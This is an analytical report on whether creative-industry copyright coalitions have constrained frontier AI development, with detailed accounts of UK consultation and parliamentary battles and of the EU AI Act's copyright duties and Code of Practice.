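# Creative industry coalitions as a constraint on frontier AI development

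## The claim, the groups behind it and what would count as a constraint

Creative industry coalitions are alliances of copyright holders, publishers, unions and artists that campaign over how AI developers use creative work. Some are older lobbying bodies that took up AI, while others formed for the purpose, starting with the Human Artistry Campaign, which more than 40 groups launched in Texas in March 2023. They all complain that companies copied books, articles, songs and pictures to train AI models without asking or paying the owners.

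The claim is that this fight has constrained the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, more than safety advocacy has. Safety advocacy here means campaigning to reduce catastrophic or loss-of-control risks from advanced AI. The claim would be surprising if true, because some safety campaigners want AI development to slow down or stop, and the creative groups do not ask for that. Their dispute is about permission and payment, so any slowdown would be a side effect. The Copyright Alliance (2025), an American umbrella body, told the White House's science and technology office that it supports "a thriving and robust AI economy" and that licences, like chips and cloud computing, are a cost of doing business. The book publishers' trade body made a similar case to the White House, promising "critical benefits for AI developers" from licensing,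 according to Publishers Weekly's *AAP Urges White House to Prioritize Copyright in AI Action Plan*.

The prediction that copyright would seriously slow AI development came from technology companies and investors. The U.S. Copyright Office collected their warnings in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). The venture capital firm a16z wrote that copyright liability would "either kill or significantly hamper" the development of AI models, and Stability AI, which makes image generators, doubted that generative AI would be possible without the US fair use defence. Firms that expect to pay have a reason to overstate the cost, while groups that hope to be paid have a reason to understate it. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 11,520 consultation responses and still called its evidence on how copyright affects AI development in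 the UK "limited and uncertain".

### How training copies works

In a training run, a developer uses a large body of data to adjust a model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Copying starts well before that, when developers collect the data. They send out crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically, or download somebody else's archive of crawled pages. Common Crawl, a free archive, holds over 250 billion pages from 17 years of crawling, and scraped text of this kind made up 82 percent of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Some developers also took books from shadow libraries, online collections of pirated books and papers. The Pile, a public dataset used to train several language models, included 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. The Copyright Office concluded that building a dataset out of copyrighted works "clearly"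 involves the owner's right to control reproduction, and most commenters agreed or did not dispute it. The argument over collection is about whether the copying has a legal excuse.

The developer then filters and stores the material. Filtering can remove most of it. For example, the team that built LAION-5B, an image dataset, discarded 90 percent of some 50 billion pairs of images and captions. The developer cleans what remains, converts it to new formats, merges it with other collections and moves it to fast storage. Most of these steps make further copies, and deleting those copies afterwards does not change whether the developer infringed.

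During training, software breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers, and has the model make predictions, such as the next word of a sentence. It then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to improve the predictions. Each batch of text is held briefly in the computer's memory, and whether that counts as a copy under American law depends on how long it stays there. One appeals court found a copy where a program remained in memory long enough for a technician to use it to diagnose errors. Another found no copy where a television stream passed through a buffer in pieces that lasted no more than 1.2 seconds.

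It is harder to say whether the finished weights are a copy of the training data. The Copyright Office thought there was a strong argument that they are a copy of any work the model has memorised closely enough to reproduce. Researchers got one image model to produce a near-identical copy of a portrait in its training data by typing in the sitter's name. But the advocacy group Public Knowledge pointed out that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, take up about 4 gigabytes and its training images about 80,000 gigabytes, so the weights cannot hold everything. These observations can both be right, since a model may memorise only some works. The question matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run, because if the weights contain copies, everyone who downloads them makes another.

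Copying continues after a model is released. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches documents while answering a question and passes them to the model, which particularly worries news publishers. Outputs can also infringe copyright when they closely resemble a protected work. A developer can often address a complaint about outputs by adding a filter to an existing model, but a complaint about data collection is more likely to slow development because it affects the data for the next training run.

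### When copying without permission is lawful

Copyright lets the author of a work, or whoever has acquired the rights, allow or forbid copying. It protects expression but not facts or ideas, so a journalist may repeat the facts in a rival's article but not its wording. Copyright is also territorial, so the law of the country where the copying takes place governs copies made for training. The UK Government expects permissive rules to draw model development towards the countries that have them, though other factors also matter.

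In the United States the main defence is fair use. A court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; how much of it the defendant used; and the effect on the market for the original. The defendant carries the burden of proof and each case turns on its facts, so the statute alone does not settle whether training is lawful. The UK, Australia, India and Canada have a narrower defence, fair dealing, which covers copying only for purposes listed in the statute, such as quotation or news reporting. The copying must also be fair.

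A text and data mining (TDM) exception lets people copy works for computer analysis without a licence. The UK has one for non-commercial research. Singapore's extends to commercial developers, and Japan's can also apply to AI development. The EU has one for scientific research and a general one, in Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive, that applies unless the owner opts out by reserving the right. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) thought that a letter to AI companies might serve as a reservation under Article 4. The Creators' Rights Alliance (2024), which represents more than 500,000 creators, sent developers such a letter, refusing any use of members' work in AI without an agreed licence. For works online, however, the reservation has to be machine-readable, so it is doubtful that a letter would work for the material that crawlers collect.

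### The groups and their demands

The News/Media Alliance (2025), which represents American news publishers, asked the administration to back rules that make crawlers identify themselves and their purpose, so that publishers can choose which ones to admit. The Association of American Publishers represents book publishers, and the Authors Guild, which represents authors, is suing OpenAI and Microsoft. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) represents record labels, which own recordings, while music publishers, who control the underlying songs, have a separate association. The Motion Picture Association represents the large film studios. SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, is concerned not only with copyright but also with the use of its members' voices and faces. Illustrators are pressing for disclosure, and Derek Brazell of the Association of Illustrators told The Art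 Newspaper (2025) that creators need to know which works companies used before anyone can credit and pay them properly.

Umbrella bodies sit above these groups. The Copyright Alliance counts over two million individual creators and 15,000 organisations. Its membership list, in Copyright Alliance's *Individual creators*, includes Disney, Universal Music Group, News Corp, several unions, and the software companies Adobe and Oracle. Some members develop generative AI themselves. The Human Artistry Campaign had grown to 180 organisations when Hypebot published *Musicians 'Stealing Isn't Innovation' Campaign Launches*. In its founding principles, published in RIAA's *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023), the campaign welcomes AI as a creative tool but calls for licences for training, consent and payment for the use of a performer's voice or likeness, complete records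 of the works used, and no new exemptions from copyright. Its 2026 campaign cites the licences that several AI companies have already signed as proof that a market is viable, according to IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech's Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026).

Britain's equivalent is the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, which launched in December 2024 (Lockheart, 2024, *Arts organisations launch Creative Rights in AI Coalition*) and has over 70 members, including AI businesses. In evidence to a House of Lords committee, it asked for disclosure of the specific works in training sets and a promise not to introduce a copyright exception for commercial text and data mining. It also wanted ministers to state that firms deploying models in the UK must follow UK copyright law in training them, even if the training happens abroad. This last request is the most ambitious,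 because copyright is territorial and firms could otherwise avoid UK law by training elsewhere.

The Digital Creators Coalition works mainly on foreign laws that affect American copyright owners. The News/Media Alliance describes it as a group of almost 50 trade organisations and industry stakeholders. In a letter to the head of the US patent office signed by forty of its members, the Digital Creators Coalition (2025) called copyright exceptions for text and data mining (TDM) "state-sanctioned theft" and denied that winning the AI race is "a zero-sum game". The headline numbers for these bodies can't be added together because the same groups appear in several of them. The RIAA, the Authors Guild, SAG-AFTRA and the News/Media Alliance all belong to the Copyright Alliance, joined the Human Artistry Campaign at its launch, and signed that letter.

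Demands for consent, payment, disclosure and control of likeness recur across the groups. None of them would cap a model's size or capabilities.

### Large owners and individual creators

The groups agree that permission should be required but disagree over who gives it and who gets the money, as authors and publishers do. The Authors Guild's *AI Licensing for Authors* says that an ordinary publishing contract does not transfer AI rights, and that authors should receive 75 to 85 percent of the revenue from most deals. Some academic presses were offering 25 percent.

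There is a similar split in film. In December 2025 The Walt Disney Company announced an agreement with OpenAI and presented it as a way to extend its storytelling while protecting creators. The Writers Guild of America East, a union of screenwriters, replied that the deal "appears to sanction its theft of our work". When Universal Music Group settled on a partnership with an AI company, the Music Artists Coalition predicted that artists would "end up on the sidelines with scraps", according to the opinion piece *Big content is taking on AI*.

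The lawyer Weinberg (2024), the most sceptical commentator on these deals, argues that large media companies are rushing to take the available licensing money before others can, and that because the terms are private, the deals set no benchmark for independent artists. *AI and Copyright* (Gunn, 2025) reports that participants in a British industry roundtable said big labels and publishers can afford costly legal proceedings to enforce their rights, while freelancers and very small firms may not be able to.

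A company with a large catalogue can sell developers access to it, and once it has, it has little reason to obstruct them. Many individual creators would rather refuse outright, but they seldom have the means to enforce a refusal. The coalitions are therefore likely to push developers more towards paying for creative work than towards halting development.

The coalitions resist one form of payment, the statutory licence, under which the law grants permission, a public body sets the payment and the owner cannot refuse. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) wrote to Australia's prime minister in November 2026 to oppose such a scheme, arguing that it would end voluntary deals, harm artists and bring "AI stagnation".

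### Five effects to look for

"Constraint" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another. Five effects are worth keeping apart.

- Lawful access to data is the amount of useful material that a developer may copy without breaking the law. A developer that copies unlawfully still has the data, so a fall in lawful access need not mean a smaller training set.
- Cost covers licence fees, settlements, damages and legal work. The figure that matters is their share of what a frontier model costs in total.
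- Disclosure is what developers reveal about their training data, whether in a public summary or under orders from a court.
- Timing or size of training runs would change if a developer postponed, shrank or cancelled a run, or ended up with a weaker model, because of copyright.
- Which firms can compete depends on who can carry the burden. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Copyright Office that a permission rule would limit competition to companies that own a trove of images or can strike a deal with an owner.

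Frontier AI development slows only if its timing or scale changes. Higher costs might burden the leading laboratories without delaying them, and could even protect them from smaller rivals.

### Telling causes apart

A coalition can be credited with any of these effects only if its campaign changed a rule or a price and that change affected a developer's decisions. The first condition is hard to establish because several pressures usually act at once. In December 2025 an Indian government department proposed a statutory licence for AI training. The Digital Creators Coalition, an interested party, says the plan stalled after objections from the US government, the creative industries and the technology sector. Creative lobbying may have stopped it, but so may US trade pressure or opposition from India's own technology industry. The UK's retreat in 2026 from its opt-out proposal also had several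 causes, including foreign court cases.

The second link can fail even where the first holds, because a country may tighten its rules while developers continue training elsewhere. Different kinds of evidence can support different links.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Where the inference stops |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative records | Which rules governments proposed, passed or dropped, and the reasons they gave | Whether any developer trained differently |
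| Court rulings and settlements | What a court held unlawful, or what past copying cost a defendant | Each case has its own facts, and the plaintiff may owe nothing to a coalition |
| Licence deals | That a developer preferred paying to its alternatives | The price of training rights alone, since most terms are private |
| Counts of sites that block crawlers | How much material owners ask crawlers to leave alone | Whether the crawlers comply |
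| Experiments with restricted training sets | How much performance a model loses without the missing data | Whether the loss is the same at frontier scale |
| Audits of disclosure | What laboratories publish about their data, and when that changed | What they leave out |
| Economic models | Who gains and who loses under stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions hold |

The experiments come closest to answering the question of timing and size, but they measure what a developer would lose by complying rather than what any developer has lost. A company's internal record of a run it postponed or cut down because of copyright would answer the question for that run. Companies have little reason to publish such a record, except perhaps when lobbying for looser rules.

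## The UK legislative record

In December 2024 the UK government proposed to let AI developers copy works for training unless the owner had opted out. Musicians, authors and publishers campaigned against the plan, and ministers dropped it in March 2026, a sequence that suggests a clear win for the creative groups. Between those dates, the House of Lords voted five times for measures meant to make developers disclose what they had trained on, and the government defeated every one in the Commons.

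### The opt-out proposal

Berry and Huang, of the law firm Linklaters, trace the argument over AI and copyright to 2020, when the government first consulted on AI and intellectual property. Its initial plan was a broad exception to copyright. A later consultation, which ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, set out four options. It had three aims: to let owners control the use of their work and charge for it, to give developers lawful access to large amounts of online material, and to let everyone see more of what goes into a model.

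| Option | What it would mean for training | Respondents who preferred it | Position since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law alone | Copying in the UK needs a licence unless a narrow exception applies | 10% | Continues by default |
| 1. Strengthen copyright | Licences in all cases, disclosure of training data, and possibly the same rules for models trained abroad | 81% | No change to the law; disclosure under review |
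| 2. Broad exception | Developers may copy any work they can lawfully access, with no opt-out | Fewest of the four | Not taken forward "at this time" |
| 3. Exception with opt-out | As option 2, unless the owner has reserved the right, with some disclosure | 3% | No longer preferred |

The government preferred option 3. Under it, a developer could have copied any work it had lawful access to, such as an open web page or an article it had paid to read, and trained a commercial model on it unless the rights holder had opted out. The opt-out would have worked like the one in the EU's copyright directive, though ministers hoped to be clearer than the EU about what counts as a valid opt-out. They said they would not go ahead unless they were confident the scheme would work.

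### Who objected, and why

Of the 11,520 responses, 10,110 came through an online form and 1,410 by email. Many copied or adapted template letters and survey answers circulated by campaigning organisations and individuals, and officials counted each response separately. The 81 percent support for option 1 is therefore a poor guide to public opinion and better evidence of how many people the creative groups could mobilise.

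Choosing option 1 made many respondents look more radical than they were. Many of them told the UK Government that they were content with existing copyright law and wanted it enforced, mainly through disclosure. Few asked for narrower exceptions. Across options 0 and 1, about nine in ten respondents opposed any new exception for AI training.

Creators objected to the opt-out in principle and because of the burden it would place on them. UK Music, which represents the music industry, argued that consent "must be obtained, never assumed". The Creators' Rights Alliance thought that individuals with many works would find it impossible to reserve their rights in all of them. The Motion Picture Association made a similar point about owners without the resources to protect themselves.

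The technology sector had its own complaints. Several foundation model developers expected that opting out would become easy and that owners would then withdraw so much material that the exception would be of little use. OpenAI feared that it would have to recheck its data for new reservations before every training run, then remove material and retrain. Some AI companies and researchers objected that option 3 was stricter than the rules in rival countries and so would not bring training to Britain. Singapore's exception, for example, has no opt-out, and American developers argue that fair use needs none either. OpenAI and Anthropic favoured a broad exception, citing legal certainty. So did the Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies and thought that the other options would favour the "tech giants".

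Creators expected too few effective opt-outs under option 3, in which case it would have worked much like option 2. Developers expected too many, which would have left things much as they were. Officials could not tell which was more likely. Google backed a modified version of option 3 alongside a separate exception for research, and some members of the trade body techUK called option 3 the "minimum bar necessary" to keep up with the EU, but it was hardly anyone's first choice.

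### The fight over the Data (Use and Access) Bill

When the consultation opened, Parliament was already considering the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which had entered the Lords in October 2024. The bill dealt with digital identity checks, data protection and the sharing of customer data, but did not change copyright law. Beeban Kidron, a film-maker and independent member of the Lords, saw a chance to add a disclosure duty to a bill that the government badly wanted.

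Her first amendments covered compliance with UK copyright law and disclosure of the crawlers developers used and the data they trained on (Hogan Lovells, 2025). The Lords passed them in January 2025 by 145 votes to 126 (Alliance News, *UK government defeat in Lords over protecting copyright from AI*, 2025). The government removed them in a Commons committee in March, and MPs later voted down a Liberal Democrat attempt to restore them.

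The bill then entered ping-pong, the stage at which it passes between the Houses until they agree on a text. The Lords restored the duty in May, and ministers struck it out by invoking financial privilege, a rule that protects the elected House's control over public money. On 19 May the Lords backed Kidron for a third time, with slightly more support than before, according to Complete Music Update's *Government should have "leapt at opportunity" to save creative industries says Kidron* (2025). This version would have required ministers to lay draft transparency regulations before Parliament within six months of publishing a report on copyright and AI. MPs rejected it on 22 May. The only formal reason they gave, printed in the House of Lords' *Commons Disagreement with Lords Amendment with a Reason* (2025), was that it would involve charges on public funds.

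Kidron's next amendment asked for less. It would have given the Secretary of State three months after the report to tell MPs how much copyright infringement he or she thought AI training involved, with a draft bill on transparency to follow (UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*). The Lords passed it by 242 to 116, according to Decision Marketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms 'ping pong' continues*. The Commons rejected it on 3 June by 317 to 185, according to Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025). The Lords insisted the next day, the government's fifth defeat, and the Commons refused again on 10 June.

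Kidron argued mainly that copyright owners struggle to enforce their rights, because they have to bring their own cases and can't sue over copying they can't see. In the debate of 4 June, which Westminster Brief reproduces from the official record, she told the government that inaction "is not neutral", because it left developers free to carry on. The minister replied that Parliament should not prejudge 11,500 consultation responses and that a draft bill might delay the reforms the Lords wanted. The minister also warned that if both Houses kept insisting, the whole bill could fall, including new offences covering intimate deepfakes and measures the government said were worth £10 billion to the economy. The warning persuaded at least one Labour peer, Lord Knight, who had not voted with the government on the issue before. Kidron answered that only the Commons could bring the bill down, and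 promised to accept whatever it decided.

Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the duty itself. She complained in Privacy Laws & Business' *Lords amend DUAB to require transparency in relation to AI models* that developers would have to disclose every work they used at any stage, from initial training to retrieval. Officials later also thought that a list of every copyrighted work might be unfeasible, though they believed developers could manage a high-level public summary.

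On 11 June Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer, proposed a last variation, under which developers would publish a statement of the copyright works they had used and how they had obtained them, except for works they had licensed. Companies could therefore avoid disclosure by paying for licences. Copyright owners would enforce the duty in court, which avoided the objection about public money. Berkeley withdrew the amendment without a vote, according to the Westminster Brief transcript of that day, and the bill passed.

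Sections 135 and 136 of the Act contain the government's concessions. Within nine months, ministers had to publish an economic assessment of all four options and a report on data access, technical controls, disclosure, licensing and enforcement, including for AI systems developed abroad. They also had to report progress after six months, and they promised working groups. They refused to impose any duty on developers or set a timetable for legislation. They also refused to take a power to act later, saying their existing powers were enough.

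### The campaign outside Parliament

The Creative Rights in AI Coalition launched the month the consultation opened, and the template responses were part of the same effort. Famous performers and writers got more attention. One peer listed Elton John, Paul McCartney, Dua Lipa, Ian McKellen, Ed Sheeran and Richard Curtis among thousands who had spoken out. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, told the authors' collecting society ALCS that the concern went well beyond the stars and that many authors had protested too (*If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer*, 2026).

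The government's margin of defeat in the Lords grew from 19 votes in January to 126 in early June. It won in the Commons by 132 votes the following day, so the campaign had much less effect there. The campaign also faced opposing pressure. Peers quoted a speech in which JD Vance, the US Vice-President, warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and several suspected that ministers had American wishes in mind. The government denied having discussed the matter with the White House.

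### What ministers published in March 2026

Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, made the required progress statement in December 2025. On 6 March 2026 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee called on ministers to rule out a new text and data mining exception and work on licensing, transparency and enforcement instead (Pinsent Masons, *Drop plans for AI-related copyright exception, UK ministers urged*, 2026). The government published its report on 18 March, the last day the Act allowed.

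Ministers wrote that they no longer preferred a broad exception with an opt-out, citing strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and the speed of change in the AI sector and abroad. They proposed no alternative. They would not legislate on disclosure for now, intervene in the licensing market, or apply UK copyright to models trained in other countries. The publishers' trade body had argued that making such a model available in Britain already infringes copyright. The government left that question to the courts, and Getty Images took its case against Stability AI to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The title of Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* suggests that some lawyers were impatient with the government's approach.

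The creative groups had defeated one proposal, but another could follow. The Lords committee had asked ministers to rule out an exception, and they did not. They discussed a narrower one, perhaps for scientific research or for uses such as online safety, which would not cover the training of general-purpose models.

The UK government's economic assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), puts no monetary value on any option and names no preferred one. Officials did not know how many copyright owners would opt out or how far copyright was holding back AI development and use, and they could see few of the terms of existing licence deals. They were not aware of any frontier model training in UK data centres.

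Officials thought that current copyright law "effectively prohibits" the training of foundation models in Britain, but there is little evidence for this. UK companies' share of the world's notable AI models fell from about 11 percent in 2010–14 to about 3 percent in 2020–24 and to none in 2025. The main change to the relevant copyright law in those years was the 2014 exception for non-commercial research, which loosened it. The remaining restrictions may have begun to matter more as models needed more data, but officials also pointed to scarce computing power and the price of energy. The figures can't separate the effect of copyright from the effects of these other factors.

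The assessment is more useful on what a strict rule might do. Officials modelled option 1 as requiring any company that offers a model in Britain to show that the model's training complied with UK copyright law, wherever it took place. Some developers would take licences, and others might delay their models or keep them out of the country. Officials cited Meta, which held back a Llama model from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation, but they also acknowledged that developers had not left the EU over its transparency rules. They had little evidence on how licence costs would compare with revenue from British customers, and without it nobody can say how likely developers are to withdraw.

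### Since the report

The government replied to the Lords committee in May 2026, and the law firm Slaughter and May noted that the reply largely repeated its March position. In Wired-GOV's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), Barbara Keeley, the committee's chair, welcomed the end of the opt-out plan and discussed the conditions that licensing would need.

The government has not yet decided whether to require AI developers by law to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. Phelan's petition on Parliament's website, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for such a duty, with enough detail for creators to recognise their own works. It passed the 10,000 signatures that oblige the government to reply. In its reply of 27 August 2026, the business and science department said that it was considering what information creators would find useful and what developers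 could reasonably provide, and that any duty would have to be "workable and proportionate".

By autumn it was unclear who in government was responsible for AI and copyright. The department that answered the petition was not the one responsible for culture, and Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, was writing to MPs from the Cabinet Office. On 13 October Dinenage wrote to Ian Murray, the creative industries minister, with six questions and asked for answers by 30 October. She first asked which minister and department were now responsible. She also asked about a consultation on digital replicas of people's voices and faces, which the government had planned for the summer, and about its review of how creators can control their work online, including best practice on disclosure. No reply appears to have been published by early December.

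### How much the campaign changed

The creative groups have a good claim to have stopped the opt-out. Ministers listed the strength of feeling in the consultation first among their reasons, and they gave way even though the largest developers wanted looser rules and Washington was hostile to tighter ones. The Lords votes also helped, though less obviously. The Act required ministers to set out the evidence on all four options by a fixed date, and they did not have enough to defend the one they had chosen.

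The creative industry coalitions were only partly responsible for the outcome. Several developers had told the government that the opt-out in option 3 was of little use to them, so it had few defenders in the industry it was meant to attract. Ministers would have had a harder decision if OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-ups had fought for it. American and European court cases also gave ministers a reason to wait.

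By blocking the opt-out exception, the campaign probably made little difference to frontier developers. Large AI companies told the consultation that they train their foundation models outside the UK, usually in the United States, and officials doubted that the exception would determine where many firms trained. On the other side of the debate, the Startup Coalition argued that developers would keep training on British works whatever British owners did, and that Britain would miss the economic benefit.

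The further-reaching proposals failed. A detailed disclosure duty on anyone selling a model in Britain would have given copyright owners evidence to use against developers, and a rule covering models trained abroad would have forced the largest companies to choose between paying those owners and leaving the British market.

The remaining law burdens small British firms more, because they often adapt other companies' models using specialist data and are less able to move that work overseas. Members of techUK complained that they struggled to get data at scale. However, only about 1 percent of UK businesses in official survey data said copyright-related legal risk was stopping or delaying their use of AI. The survey covers businesses in general, so it is weak evidence about the few that train models themselves.

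## The EU legislative record

The opt-out rule that British ministers dropped in March 2026 has been EU law since 2019. European creative groups started from a weaker position than British ones because commercial developers already had permission to copy, and the groups could only attach conditions to it. They got two conditions into the AI Act of 2024. Developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for respecting opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data.

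### The 2019 opt-out

The general exception in Article 4 of the EU copyright directive lets users copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. They may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires and do not have to compensate the owner. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), which advises the EU's Court of Justice, quotes the definition of mining as "any automated analytical technique" for extracting information such as patterns and correlations from text and data. The exception also covers commercial mining, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*.

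The permission does not apply where the owner has "expressly reserved" the right. The law firm Reed Smith (2024) called this condition a concession to rights holders at the very last stage of the negotiations. Copyright lobbying had therefore narrowed lawful access to data in Europe three years before ChatGPT's release.

Owners must make reservations for online works machine-readable, and most use robots.txt, the file in which website operators ask crawlers to stay out. The directive's preamble mentions metadata and a site's terms and conditions, but lawyers disagree about whether terms in ordinary prose are machine-readable. For offline works, a contract or a public declaration can be enough.

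Robots.txt applies to websites, not individual works, so a photographer whose pictures appear in an online magazine cannot edit the magazine's file. Article 4 also has no rule for works that a developer copied before the owner opted out. *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission from the free-licensing non-profit Creative Commons, complained that there was no agreed standard and that crawlers ignored robots.txt. It proposed an EU registry of opt-outs. The technology industry is wary of official schemes. Wham's *Copyright & AI* (2026) warned that compulsory but ineffective opt-out tools would make AI development harder and more expensive, and favoured international standards instead.

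Some lawyers object to any opt-out because the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, forbids countries to make protection depend on a formality. Bersh argues in *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne* that Article 4 evades that rule. Defenders can reply that the treaty allows limited exceptions to copyright and that the opt-out only narrows one of them. The dispute matters to the registry because one that owners had to join would look much more like a formality.

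### The two duties in the AI Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no copyright duties for model developers. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, authors, publishers and music companies pressed for them. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to make developers of generative models publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Negotiators kept a version of this rule in the deal they reached that December, and also required developers to have a policy on opt-outs. The creative groups deserve much of the credit for these duties, although legislators might not have looked at general-purpose models at all without the sudden popularity of chatbots.

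Article 53 contains both duties. Point (c) requires a developer to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4. Point (d) requires it to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training.

The first duty weakened an argument made by many rights holders, who deny that the Article 4 exception covers generative AI because legislators wrote it before such models were in wide use. By requiring developers to honour Article 4 reservations, legislators assumed that the exception applies. Advocate General Szpunar took the same view in *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2026), but his opinion does not bind the judges.

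Neither duty requires a developer to prove that it copied each work lawfully. It needs permission only for works whose owners have opted out, and under the Act's preamble, regulators will not check the training data work by work. The summary is similarly general. Under the template that the Commission issued in July 2025, a developer lists the large public datasets it used, its crawlers and when they ran, and the top 10 percent of the web domains it scraped. Smaller firms list 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A newspaper can look for its own address in the list, but a novelist can rarely tell from it whether a particular book was in the data. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) recommends that developers answer owners' questions about particular domains, but developers are free to refuse.

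### Models trained outside the EU

Copyright is territorial and American laboratories train mostly in the United States, so a duty that covered only copying in Europe would miss nearly all frontier training. Legislators tried to close this gap with recital 106 in the Act's preamble. Under the recital, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market should meet the copyright policy duty wherever the copying took place, so that nobody gains an advantage from looser rules elsewhere.

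A recital helps judges interpret a law but can't create an obligation that the articles lack. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a developer that copied a book in Virginia can argue that EU copyright law didn't apply to the copying. On this reading, the policy only has to cover copying done in Europe. On the other reading, the Act is a product rule, so the EU can make respect for opt-outs a condition of selling a model there, just as it sets conditions for selling cars built abroad. A developer in breach would then face a fine from the regulator, but the author of the book would still have no infringement claim in Europe.

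The second reading fits the purpose of the Act better, but no court has settled the matter. Szpunar addressed training abroad among the issues he considered hypothetical in that case, and some of his views there were provisional.

### The Code of Practice

Article 53 is short, so the Commission had 13 independent experts write a voluntary Code of Practice on how to comply with it. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. It was due on 2 May 2025 (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*) but came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties took effect.

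Signatories to the copyright chapter promise to keep a copyright policy, use crawlers that obey robots.txt, and not bypass paywalls. They also promise to exclude websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistently infringing copyright, take steps against infringing outputs, and name a contact for complaints. The promise about crawlers is not limited to Europe, so the Code avoids part of the territorial problem for companies that sign.

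The experts weakened the chapter over successive drafts. The first, from November 2024, would have required signatories to carry out copyright checks before contracting with another party for a dataset. The third, from March 2025, required only reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers used to build such a dataset had obeyed robots.txt. The final text contains neither commitment. This is a large omission because developers rely heavily on archives crawled by others, which commitments about a company's own crawlers do not cover. The experts also encouraged, but did not require, signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy.

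Creators' and rights holders' organisations said having no code would be better than adopting the third draft. They objected to its repeated use of "reasonable efforts" and its reliance on robots.txt, which many rights holders cannot control. In July 2025 a broad coalition of these organisations rejected both the final Code and the summary template, calling the outcome a betrayal of the Act's aims. They had taken part in the drafting and thought the experts had largely ignored them.

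Some developers found even the weakened chapter too strict. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It lists xAI separately, as a signatory to only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, and the big Chinese developers are not listed either.

xAI and Meta gave different reasons. In a statement quoted by Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*, xAI said that it supported AI safety but that the Code's "copyright provisions are an over-reach". Meta complained that the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews (2025). So one frontier developer, xAI, found the creative groups' demands harder to accept than the safety ones. But refusing was easy, because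 a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, so some may have signed for those benefits rather than because they accepted the copyright terms.

### The Parliament's resolution of March 2026

The European Parliament returned to the subject with *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution drafted by Axel Voss, a German conservative. Members adopted it on 10 March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary. Such resolutions are non-binding requests to the Commission, which alone can propose EU legislation.

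Members thought current copyright law insufficient and wanted an additional licensing framework. In the preamble to the resolution, they demanded an itemised list of every protected work in a training set, though the numbered requests are softer and allow for trade secrets. If a developer failed to be transparent, a court would presume that it had used the works in question unless the developer proved otherwise, and a developer that lost would pay the owner's reasonable legal costs. The EU's intellectual property office would keep a central list of opt-outs and help to arrange voluntary collective licences. Members rejected a single global licence for a flat fee, as the Digital Creators Coalition rejected a statutory licence in Australia. They also urged the Code's signatories to publish their copyright policies and to answer complaints within a set time.

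Paragraph 16, which goes furthest, would apply EU copyright law to any model on the EU market, wherever it was trained, and bar models that did not comply. The resolution's wording suggests that members were unsure whether EU law already contained such a rule. Paragraph 16 presents the rule as an interpretation of existing law, citing recital 106, but the preamble says that territoriality "must be adapted", and only as far as EU and international law permit.

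The Commission's written reply was friendly and mostly noncommittal. The Commission said it would "explore the need" for new licensing measures and for further ways to help owners get information, and that it was reviewing the 2019 directive. It was also running a process to agree on machine-readable opt-outs and had nearly finished a study of a registry that would recognise works by digital fingerprint, which could help owners whose works appear on other people's sites. It grouped its answers by paragraph number but gave none for paragraph 16, and it did not commit to the presumption of use.

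Pressure for legislation has continued. The Commission held a consultation on AI and copyright, among other subjects, from 29 September to 3 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Two weeks later, Germany and ten other member states urged the Commission to propose new copyright legislation for AI, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026).

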